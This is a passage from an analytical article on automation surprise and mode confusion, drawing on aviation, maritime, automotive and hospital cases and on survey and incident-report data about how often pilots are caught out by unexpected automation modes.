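Until 10:13:43, the autopilot compensated silently, much as in the fuel leak that Norman described. The bank hardly changed while the autopilot's correction tripled, and the heading drifted by only about four degrees in almost three minutes. Apart from the airspeed indicator, the turned wheel was the only cockpit instrument or control that gave any sign that control was being lost. The captain did not include the wheel in his regular scan, and he did not have his hands on it because the autopilot was flying.

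The captain was worried about the falling airspeed and concentrated on it almost exclusively. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The control wheel returned to the centre within a few seconds, removing the correction that had been slowing the roll. The 747 rolled onto its back and fell 10,310 ft in 33 seconds. The captain could not make sense of his instruments in the cloud and regained control only after seeing the horizon at about 11,000 ft. The forces reached about 5 g and tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

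The NTSB gave the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It had good grounds. The procedure in his training manual for an engine failure was to disconnect the autopilot while centring the wheel with rudder trim. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month without an upset. For the 50 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed a growing bank.

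But the NTSB also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that part of the problem began earlier. An alert when the wheel reached its limit would have come 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, while the wings were still almost level. An alert at half the limit would have given him 100 to 130 seconds. The NTSB made no new recommendations, for such an alert or anything else, but repeated its support for a crew coordination programme it had already recommended. A captain absorbed in one instrument might have ignored another signal, but he could have heard an audible alert wherever he was looking.

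### The Merlin: two healthy engines that looked as if they had failed

In the Merlin accident, the automatic action was harmless in itself. On the night of 4 September 2024, a Royal Navy Merlin helicopter was practising deck landings with the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth in the English Channel. According to a Defence Safety Authority inquiry, reported by the British news site UKNIP, a component in engine 2's fuel system failed, causing the engine to produce too much power. Automatic systems responded by reducing power from engines 1 and 3.

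The Merlin's three engines turn the same rotor, so they share its load. Suppose each normally supplies a third of the power. If a fault raises engine 2 to 60% of the total and the rotor needs no more power than before, the other two must fall to 20% each. The healthy engines then look weaker than the faulty one. According to LBC's *Royal Navy pilot, 31, died in helicopter crash*, the helicopter reduced the other engines' power as intended, but the crew had no indication of which engine was at fault.

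The warnings led the crew to believe that engines 1 and 3 had failed. Lieutenant Rhodri Leyshon, the pilot at the controls, said three times in 21 seconds that they were flying on one engine, and nobody formally challenged him. The crew made an emergency call and turned towards the ship for a running landing, in which a helicopter touches down while still moving forward. The investigators thought the landing would "almost certainly" have worked.

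About a minute into the emergency, the commander talked about shutting down the two engines the crew thought had failed. Someone then moved both switches straight from "flight" to "off" without getting confirmation from the second crew member, as procedures required. That left only engine 2, which soon reached its speed limit and shut down automatically. Such a shutdown makes sense when other engines can take over, but the crew had already turned them off. The helicopter hit the sea three minutes after the original failure. Leyshon was unable to escape and died.

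Besides faulting the display, the inquiry found that "skill fade", a decline in ability through lack of practice, had very likely hampered the crew. Both pilots were overdue for deck-landing practice. LBC reported that the crew members had each worked in isolation on separate problems. *Defence Safety Authority Report Into Merlin Mk4 Crash Identifies Chain Of Failures*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, lists the warning systems among several connected failures. Some of the inquiry's 44 recommendations concern cockpit warnings.

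Telling the crew what the system had done would probably have made more difference here than on the MAX, because the helicopter was still flyable and nobody needed to overpower the automation. A message that engine 2 was producing too much power, and that the system had reduced engines 1 and 3 to compensate, would have contradicted the diagnosis that led to the shutdown. The crew had noticed the change but didn't know the reason for it, and a message reporting only that the power of engines 1 and 3 had fallen would have strengthened their mistake.

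### A system that takes control from fighter pilots

Some protective functions take control more forcefully than MCAS did and still have a good record. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

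The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in the last two months of that year by flying F-16s into the ground or sea. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The laboratory says 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into terrain and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

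Its designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, don't impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the system should not intervene if it can't do so safely. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon distrust a system that kept pulling them up.

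An older version of the system gave warnings but could not take control. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalled that its warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and that some were false. A warning is also useless to an unconscious pilot. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who blacked out under high g-forces and lived because Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. He could not have understood an announcement while unconscious, so he had to be told about the system before the flight, in training.

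A conscious pilot also gets a visual cue on the head-up display, which projects information onto a glass screen in front of the pilot. Two chevrons move together as the aircraft nears the point of automatic recovery, and they meet when the system takes over. The pilot can therefore see the intervention coming and prevent it by pulling up first. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

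The timing of the action matters as much as the display. Auto GCAS waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, makes one brief and unmistakable manoeuvre, and stops. The F-16 pilot can override the recovery. The 747's autopilot corrected gradually for minutes, until the captain disconnected it. MCAS kept activating after the pilots had opposed it, though their opposition should have been treated as evidence of a fault in the sensor or in the function itself. The Merlin's engine control worked as it should have, but the crew had no cue like the chevrons to connect the loss of power with its cause.

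The F-16's record is still weaker evidence than the number of saves suggests. The counts come from organisations that developed or sell the system, and deciding that a pilot would otherwise have died takes some judgement, although the case of the unconscious trainee is clear. A full assessment would also need the number of unnecessary recoveries and any harm they caused. The design may not transfer easily to airliners. A fighter can pull up hard at the last moment, but an airliner carrying passengers has to start much earlier, when it is less certain that the pilots have missed the danger.

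## Cases at sea, on the road and in hospitals

A ship's crew usually has much longer than a pilot to notice that something is wrong. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 33 hours before it ran aground east of Nantucket on 10 June 1995, in clear weather and 17 nautical miles from where they thought it was. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable.

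### How the Royal Majesty lost its position

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. Its autopilot was in navigation mode, which used positions from a GPS receiver to steer along a programmed track and correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable separated enough to interrupt the signal. The signal returned briefly, but at about 1.12 pm the ship lost it for the rest of the voyage.

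The receiver switched by itself to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to. Dead reckoning starts from the last known position and adds the distance and direction travelled, which the receiver took from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. The estimate gradually goes wrong if wind or current pushes the ship sideways, and that day both were pushing it west-southwest.

The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, then showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for no satellite solution, in very small letters on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The installer had not used its connection for a loud external alarm, and the display on the main console did not change.

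All the watch officers knew what the two labels meant and had seen them on earlier voyages. They testified that they did not see them on this voyage, although every hour they plotted the ship's position from coordinates on the same small screen. The labels were available in Woods and Sarter's sense, but the officers were looking at the screen for the coordinates.

The autopilot also did not detect the change. The receiver marked each position it sent as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to check that mark. Its engineers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop sending. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to read the mark. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so its output was still labelled as GPS. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should have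 used the mark, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard.

### An alarm that compared a position with itself

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate *E* and compared it with the position *P* from the receiver. The alarm sounded if

|*P* − *E*| > 200 metres

This works while *P* comes from satellites. Once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly no matter how far the ship had drifted.

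An error of 17 miles in 33 hours is an average drift of about half a knot, which would have put the ship 200 metres off its track in 13 minutes. A second navigation system, Loran-C, used radio stations on land and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The autopilot could take its position from either system but could not compare them. Near Bermuda, the two could differ by up to a mile even when both were working, so an automatic comparison would have needed a wider margin there. Even with a one-mile margin, it would have detected the drift after about two hours.

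The crew's experience also misled them. The GPS signal had often become unreliable for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". When it did, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the loud alarm usually sounded, so they could reasonably conclude that they would know if the GPS failed. The officers came to rely on the backup alarm and stopped checking the labels it was meant to back up. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry.

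### The evidence outside the window

By the evening of 10 June, there were signs of trouble that had nothing to do with the displays.

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6.45 pm | Radar shows a buoy about where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be | The chief officer assumes it is that buoy, and can't confirm it by eye because of glare |
| About 8.30 pm | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but takes no action |
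| About 9.45 pm | The captain asks whether the second buoy has come into view | The second officer says yes, although he has not seen it |
| Shortly after 10.10 pm | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer takes no action |
| 10.20 pm | The ship veers sharply | The second officer switches to manual steering |
| 10.25 pm | The ship runs aground | |

The buoy on the radar probably marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes, and it happened to appear when and where the chief officer expected a different buoy. The red lights were on Nantucket. The second officer said he had reported seeing the missing buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked it up. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual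 three metres.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the drift, which at its average rate would already have put the ship some 14 miles off its track by 5 pm. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the NTSB concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". This overstates the case, since the probable cause included the second officer's failure to act on the signs, and the NTSB said that good watchkeeping would have prevented the grounding. The objection does identify a limit to the explanation from aviation, however. Mode confusion explains how the ship ended up 17 miles off course, but only partly explains why an officer told his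 captain that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't.

### Steering that moved to another console

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain changed the state of their ship's controls without realising it. Early on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. According to ISHN's *Collision that killed ten sailors was due to insufficient training*, one sailor at the helm was controlling both steering and thrust. The commanding officer ordered a sailor to a second console, the lee helm, and the crew began transferring thrust control to it.

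They unintentionally transferred the steering as well. It was now working from the lee helm, but the helmsman could no longer steer from his console, and the crew believed the steering had failed. The wheel would have had no effect in either case, so the crew could not tell a transfer from a failure without knowing which console was in control.

This was possible because the steering was in "backup manual" mode, which lets one person take steering from another console alone. The normal "computer-assisted" mode requires two people to act before steering moves between consoles. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* notes that crews of this and similar ships commonly used backup manual, although written guidance named computer-assisted as the normal mode.

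While the crew tried to regain control, the port and starboard throttles were at different settings, and another steering station briefly turned the rudder to port. The destroyer swung into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. According to GlobalSpec, about three minutes passed between the report of lost steering and the collision. A ship moving at 18 knots covers 0.9 nautical miles in that time. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the NTSB thought the destroyer could still have avoided the tanker until half a minute before the impact. Some people on the bridge did not know a collision was coming.

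The NTSB found that the probable cause was poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor. According to the findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the touch-screen controls made the crew's mistakes more likely, and the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between consoles. The NTSB asked the Navy to keep such ships in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens with mechanical controls, Professional Mariner reported.

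One of Woods and Sarter's three conditions for a surprise is that the system acts without an instruction. That condition was missing on the McCain, because someone had just operated the controls. But the helmsman had not asked to give up the steering, so the change was as unexpected to him as one the system had made on its own. Requiring two people to act would have been a better safeguard than a clearer label, because it would have made the helmsman part of the transfer.

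### Cars that steer part of the time

Many new cars combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other traffic, with lane centring, which steers. Engineers call this combination partial automation, or Level 2, and the driver must watch the road throughout. Drivers can be unsure whether such a car is in manual or automated mode, or which automated mode it is in, according to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of research. Being wrong about the mode is more dangerous than being unsure, because an unsure driver has a reason to check. According to *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), drivers may also misunderstand their responsibilities in each mode.

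Drivers are easily confused because lane centring generally needs visible lane markings, while cruise control can work without them. If the markings fade, a car may stop steering but continue to control its speed. The driver still feels it slow down and speed up with the traffic, which suggests that the automation is on.

On a bend, the driver has very little time to discover the change. Suppose the steering stops and the car goes straight on at speed *v* where the road curves with radius *R*. After a time *t*, its sideways distance from the middle of the lane is roughly

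*d* = (*v* × *t*)² / (2 × *R*)

A car six feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has three feet to spare on each side. If it goes straight at 70 mph where the road bends gently, with a radius of 3,000 feet, it starts to leave the lane after about 1.3 seconds. An alert that begins when the car crosses the line would therefore be late for a driver whose hands are off the wheel.

Drivers can also switch off automated steering without meaning to. In some designs, a nudge on the wheel to avoid a pothole cancels lane centring but leaves the cruise control on. Other systems, including Ford's BlueCruise, allow "cooperative steering", in which the driver can make small corrections without turning the system off. This removes one cause of mode confusion and may also help keep drivers involved, according to work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura that the NTSB cites.

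### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night without braking. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia.

BlueCruise has two modes. In both, a camera checks where the driver is looking. The hands-free mode works only on approved highways with separate entrance and exit ramps. The hands-required mode works on more roads and also checks for the driver's hands on the wheel. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode by itself. Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel.

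Data from the San Antonio trip include two changes from hands-free to hands-required, each with a visual alert telling the driver to hold the wheel. Both times, the car detected his hands within two seconds, but two alerts to one driver are weak evidence that such alerts work. Other data from the trip show further mode changes but not whether the driver or the car made them, so an investigator could not use these data to count the changes the driver had not requested.

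The cruise control also had a limit that the owner's manual did not mention. Above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because at high speed the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, the car might brake for the same obstacle. Degani and Heymann would count this 65 mph threshold among the conditions a user has to know about, since it changes whether the car stops. Both Fords were above it when they crashed, at 74.7 and 72.4 mph. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not activate either, and Ford said it would not expect such systems to activate reliably in those conditions.

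The NTSB attributed both crashes to distraction and over-reliance on the automation, along with alcohol in Philadelphia, and did not find mode confusion in either. The San Antonio driver told police that BlueCruise was on, so he apparently knew which mode the car was in. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for one second in total, over three glances, and spent the rest looking at the screen that would have shown his route. Even if he had known about the 65 mph limit, he would still have had to see the stopped car.

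The car's monitoring rated him as attentive during those five seconds. It issued an alert after a driver had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, requires systems to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A system built to that standard would probably have warned him again. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. When investigators tested a similar car with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded that the person was looking through the windshield.

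The NTSB recommended that regulators require cars to record when partial automation is available and engaged, when it will not engage, and what alerts it gives. The journalist Shepardson reported that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had three investigations of Ford's BlueCruise pending, and that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

Research cited by the NTSB shows why more dependable steering might not solve the problem. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared two systems from the same manufacturer and found that drivers turned to other tasks considerably more often with the later one, which steered for longer stretches. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than when driving manually, and thought it was safer to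 do so. These findings are about attention and attitudes rather than mode awareness, which would have to be measured by asking drivers, at unexpected moments, which functions were on and comparing their answers with the car's records.

### The same number in two units

Hospital equipment can produce a mode error much like the one investigators suspected at Strasbourg, where a single window showed either an angle or a rate of descent. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate, may let the nurse enter that rate as either a dose (milligrams per hour) or a volume (millilitres per hour).

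Suppose the drug has a concentration of *c* milligrams per millilitre, and the nurse enters the number *N*, meaning a dose. If the pump is in volume mode, the patient receives

*N* × *c* milligrams per hour

With *N* = 4 and *c* = 5, that is 20 milligrams an hour instead of 4. But if the concentration is 1 milligram per millilitre, the two modes deliver the same dose, so a nurse who usually works with that concentration could choose the wrong mode for months without consequence. The same mistake would cause harm only at a different concentration.

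The pump would also give little sign of trouble, because it would be delivering exactly what it was set to deliver. A 50-millilitre syringe would run out in 12.5 hours instead of 62.5, but a fast-acting drug could harm the patient long before anyone noticed. This example shows how such an error could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Unlike in most of the aviation cases, the pump doesn't change mode by itself, so the remedy is simpler. The pump should show the unit beside the number, and the nurse should confirm the resulting dose before the infusion starts.

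### Training, time and a second person

| | Training on the automation | Time to recover | Who else could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on approach | Formal courses, though often limited to basic modes | Roughly one to two minutes | A second pilot |
| Royal Majesty | Three weeks on the job for the second officer, with no classroom or simulator course | About 33 hours | The captain, other officers and lookouts |
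| USS John S. McCain | Inadequate, according to the NTSB | About three minutes | Several people on the bridge |
| Partly automated car | Often only the owner's manual | Seconds | Usually nobody |
| Infusion pump | Varies between hospitals | Minutes to hours, depending on the drug | A colleague, if one checks the settings |

The Royal Majesty's crew had roughly a thousand times as long to notice the problem as an airline crew has on approach, but the extra time helped less than one might expect. For most of the voyage they were in open ocean with nothing in sight to contradict the display, so the time was useful only if they checked another source, such as Loran-C, which was available throughout.

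A second person is also of limited use without separate information. The Royal Majesty's captain repeatedly visited the bridge to check the ship's progress, but he looked at the same map and at positions his officers had copied from the same receiver. The lookouts had independent evidence, but they reported it only to the second officer, who didn't pass it on. A driver alone in a car has no second person to help. The camera can partly make up for this if it detects inattention reliably, but it tracks the driver's eyes, which don't show whether the driver knows that the car has stopped steering.

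## How often it happens: surveys, incident reports and observed flights

Accident investigations show that an unnoticed mode change can be fatal, but they don't show how many such changes end harmlessly. Researchers have tried to estimate that number by surveying airline pilots, reading the incident reports pilots file, and observing crews from the cockpit's spare seat. Their figures differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

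### Surveys of pilots

In 1986 and again in 1987, Earl Wiener asked volunteers who flew the Boeing 757, one of the first computerised airliners, whether they agreed with a series of statements about its automation. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. These answers don't show how often pilots were surprised, because a pilot surprised every week and one surprised once a year could both tick "agree".

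Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to rate the same two statements and got similar results. They also asked the pilots to describe actual surprises. The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation (VNAV), with 38 reports about its logic and calculations alone. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the autopilot had switched from vertical speed mode to level change because the airspeed had moved too far from its target. This switch can sharply change the rate of climb or descent.

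In one case, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 ft, but controllers told them to level off at 29,000 ft. They didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 ft a minute to get back to the planned path. The speed rose to the aircraft's limit, and the descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

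Sarter and Woods wanted to know what kinds of surprise occurred. Their survey was well suited to that, but it provides little evidence of how often surprises occurred. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who were sent it replied (about 15%), and pilots with a striking surprise to report had more reason to reply. The pilots could also describe events from any time in their experience of the aircraft.

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year, based on the same survey of 200 Dutch pilots that *Models of Automation Surprise* used. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, and they expected a pilot to have one serious enough to report every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and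 on duty periods of over eight hours. The survey's definition was broad, however, because an equipment fault can make a pilot ask "What is it doing now?" as easily as a mode change can.

Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, adapted the Dutch questions but asked specifically about mode confusion. Their 145 respondents reported an average of 2.01 events (margin of error 0.40) in their last year of operations. AVI-GO's *Automation Surprise* gives what appears to be the same result but credits it to Joris Field.

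A third of the pilots reported no events, and about half reported one to three. The pilots chose from ranges, so the average depends on the number assigned to each range. The average is 2.01 if each range is counted as its midpoint and the one pilot who ticked "more than 20" is counted as 20. That pilot also said mode confusion happened to him "rarely", so he may have ticked the wrong box. Without him, the average is about 1.9.

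A narrower question should produce a lower figure than the Dutch one, but the samples differ too. Albano and colleagues recruited mainly through an association of pilots at the Brazilian airline Gol, and 81% of their respondents flew the Boeing 737. They ran the survey in June 2021, so for many pilots the "last year of operations" included months of reduced flying during the pandemic. Two a year may therefore understate the rate per flight.

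### From a yearly figure to a rate per flight

The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month. Assuming that they flew this many in all 12 months, the rate for one pilot is

3 ÷ (28 × 12) = 3 ÷ 336 ≈ 0.009

or about one surprise in 112 flights. If holidays and training reduced the year to ten months of flying, it would be one in 93. This is a rough figure, because it divides an average number of surprises by a median number of flights, and some of the pilots flew as few as three flights a month.

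An airliner has at least two pilots. About one flight in 112 would include a surprise if the same event always surprised both, and one in 56 if they were always surprised on different flights. An airline with 500 flights a day could expect between four and nine surprises daily, with fewer than one a day leading to an undesired aircraft state.

The Dutch survey's estimate is far higher than the French commission's estimate for the Strasbourg type of error, which is about one flight in 50,000, assuming two hours a flight. The two estimates are compatible because the commission counted only one kind of error, while the survey counted every kind of surprise, including those that lasted a second or two.

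### What pilots put in incident reports

US airline pilots can report safety problems voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched its database for reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. They found 558, of which 234 described a surprise.

In 64% of these cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Trippe and Mauro classed only ten reports, about 4%, as unexpected mode changes with no effect yet on the controls or flight path. Mode changes may have caused more of the surprises than this, because events were classified by what had surprised the crew. If a crew discovered a mode change because the aircraft missed its altitude, the event would count as an altitude deviation.

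Trippe and Mauro identified what set off the surprise in 213 cases, and in 66% of those it was a pilot's mistake in operating the automation. About half of those mistakes happened while the pilots were trying to carry out an air traffic control instruction, and another fifth while they were dealing with an equipment problem, so the figure doesn't clearly support the manufacturers' complaint about misuse. Trippe and Mauro recommended better training, displays that predict the flight path, and changes to arrival and approach procedures so that controllers would need to give fewer late instructions.

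The reports can't give a rate, because pilots decide which events to report. Another survey, by the pilot Hemant Bhana, took place at an airline with about 6,000 pilots. If each had one reportable surprise every three years, the low end of the Dutch estimate, that airline's pilots alone would have about 2,000 a year. Trippe and Mauro found 234 from all US airlines. Dutch and American pilots may differ, and some reports may have gone only to the airline, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most reportable surprises never reach the database.

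The surprises that lead to incident reports are probably a biased sample, because a pilot has more reason to file a report when a controller has already seen the deviation. In the Dutch and Brazilian surveys, no pilot said air traffic control had discovered the surprise. In the US reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of those in which the aircraft had left its course.

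### Descents, approaches and VNAV

Despite these biases, the studies largely agree on where problems occur. Trippe and Mauro found that 55% of surprises occurred during arrival and approach and only 13% in cruise, although cruise is often the longest part of a flight. Of the Brazilian pilots, 36% named the approach as the phase most prone to mode confusion, 23% a go-around and 22% the descent, while none named cruise. 89% said the vertical path and its speed had the most confusing modes. The Brazilian pilots' answers are opinions about where confusion is likely, not counts of where it happened, but incident reports show a similar pattern. Albano and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Vakil and others of 300 voluntary reports, in which more than 85% of mode transition problems concerned the vertical path and speed.

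Three parts of VNAV accounted for about 60% of the answers when the Brazilian pilots named the modes that had confused or surprised them. Pilots select VNAV with a single button, but it has several modes with different aims. In a descent, VNAV PTH follows a path that the computer has calculated from the forecast wind. If the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the aircraft speeds up to stay on the path. The computer limits this speed and lets the aircraft rise no more than 150 ft above the path. If the aircraft still can't keep to the path, VNAV switches to VNAV SPD, which holds the speed and stops following the path. The aircraft may then miss an altitude restriction. The data-entry screen shows "DRAG REQUIRED", but according to research cited by Albano and colleagues, the message appears only after the problem has begun.

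Pilots also find such behaviour hard to explain when they have time to think. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to read several short scenarios and explain why a correctly working system had behaved as it did. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

| Event to explain | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
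|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway | 83% |
| The pilot selects a lower altitude during altitude capture, and the aircraft keeps climbing | 49% |
| The pilot selects a new heading just after take-off, and the aircraft flies straight on | 48% |
| The pilot enters a change of runway, and the aircraft doesn't join the new approach | 29% |
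| In a correctly programmed VNAV descent, the aircraft misses its altitude restrictions | 21% |

A pilot flying by hand could make the first of these errors the same way the autopilot does, by turning too late or too gently. The last two depend on calculations that the cockpit doesn't show. Neither flying hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the scores, which suggests that pilots don't simply pick up this knowledge on the job. The scenarios covered systems that some pilots may not have flown, so the percentages probably understate what they knew about their own aircraft. The pattern matches Vakil and Hansman's web survey, in which pilots had the most difficulty with complex transitions.

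The Brazilian sample probably overstates VNAV's share of surprises, because so many of the pilots flew the 737. Pilots also use VNAV a lot, and none of these studies divided the number of surprises by the time spent in each mode.

### What the official reviews concluded

The FAA's 1996 report found weaknesses in how well crews understood automation and kept track of its modes. In 2006 government and industry set up the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which, according to Rosenkrans, assessed how well airlines had dealt with such weaknesses. According to Albano and colleagues, the group's 2013 report found that mode confusion errors were still occurring, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene.

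AVI-GO reports that the 2013 review found that automation surprise was a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents it examined. These percentages may be unreliable, because the article appears to have made a mistake about the Brazilian survey. Even if they are right, they describe only flights that had an accident or incident, so they can't be compared with the rate of one flight in 112.

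Between 2010 and 2014, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also sponsored a study of 18 events from roughly the previous ten years in which crews had lost track of what their aircraft was doing. The study identified 12 recurring problems, according to Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues in *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness*. The safety team then recommended measures to improve crews' awareness of the aircraft's attitude, energy (its combination of speed and height) and systems, which led NASA to test new displays. A study of 18 chosen events can show which problems recur among serious cases, but not how common they are.

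The reviewers doubted that training alone would be enough. But 86% of the Brazilian respondents thought the best remedy was either training or monitoring and calling out modes more carefully, while 14% chose better cockpit alerts.

There is little sign that the problem has gone away. In an article on vertical navigation (VNAV) automation, AIN (2024) noted that the most common crew errors in a recent issue of *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, were the same as in the past, and that airspace procedures now depend more on VNAV. The newsletter includes a report of a regional jet crew who missed a change of vertical mode while descending to 3,000 ft. By the time they corrected it, the aircraft may already have been far from its intended path.

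### What observers saw and what pilots said

Observers in the cockpit don't have to rely on pilots' memories. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describe 60 flights by three airlines on which observers recorded 899 deviations from good practice, or about 15 a flight. Of these, 391 were failures of monitoring:

- 211 omitted callouts, such as the one due 1,000 ft before an assigned altitude
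- 113 omitted verifications, such as not checking an altitude the other pilot had set
- 67 occasions when a pilot was not watching the aircraft, often as it turned or levelled off on autopilot

The crews caught only about 6% of the monitoring failures, compared with more than 35% of the mistakes in primary procedures. Captains caught 28% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12% of those made by captains. Monitoring also tended to lapse when pilots were busiest. On one flight, the monitoring pilot missed the callout at 1,000 ft above the airport while the crew were working to descend more steeply after a late clearance.

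The study shows how often a mode change could occur when nobody was looking. It doesn't count cases of mode confusion, because an observer can see that a pilot didn't call out an altitude but not which mode the pilot believed was active. Some omissions were sensible because the pilot had something more urgent to do, and the observers couldn't tell whether a silent colleague had missed a deviation or had decided not to mention it.

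In Bhana's survey of about 275 pilots at one airline (AeroSafety World, 2010), 76% said that they deliberately checked the mode at least 86% of the time when starting a descent, levelling off or making a similar change. Only 20% said they checked it that often after an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin. The airline's manual had an instruction in bold type to be aware of the modes in all phases of flight, but very little guidance on checking them after an interruption. Bhana attributed the difference to this guidance, though pilots may also have been more willing to claim a habit that the manual required.

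The two studies may be consistent. If each of the 60 observed flights had a total of ten turns and level-offs, the 67 lapses would be about 11% of 600, which is compatible with pilots watching nearly 90% of the time. Bhana calculated a margin of error of 5.8% for his survey, but that covers only chance variation, not the possibility that careful pilots were more likely to reply or that pilots overestimated how often they check.

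Many of the pilots in *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) distrusted the automation most during mode changes. One described treating it like "a bad copilot" at such times, and several said they read each mode aloud so that the other pilot would look too.

### Confusion that nobody notices

Crews sometimes hold a false belief about the mode but change mode for another reason before the aircraft does anything unexpected, so they have no surprise to report. The crews on the Cairns aircraft's two earlier departures also had nothing to report.

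If pilots eventually notice a fraction *p* of their mode confusions and report *r* of them a year, the true number is

*r* ÷ *p*

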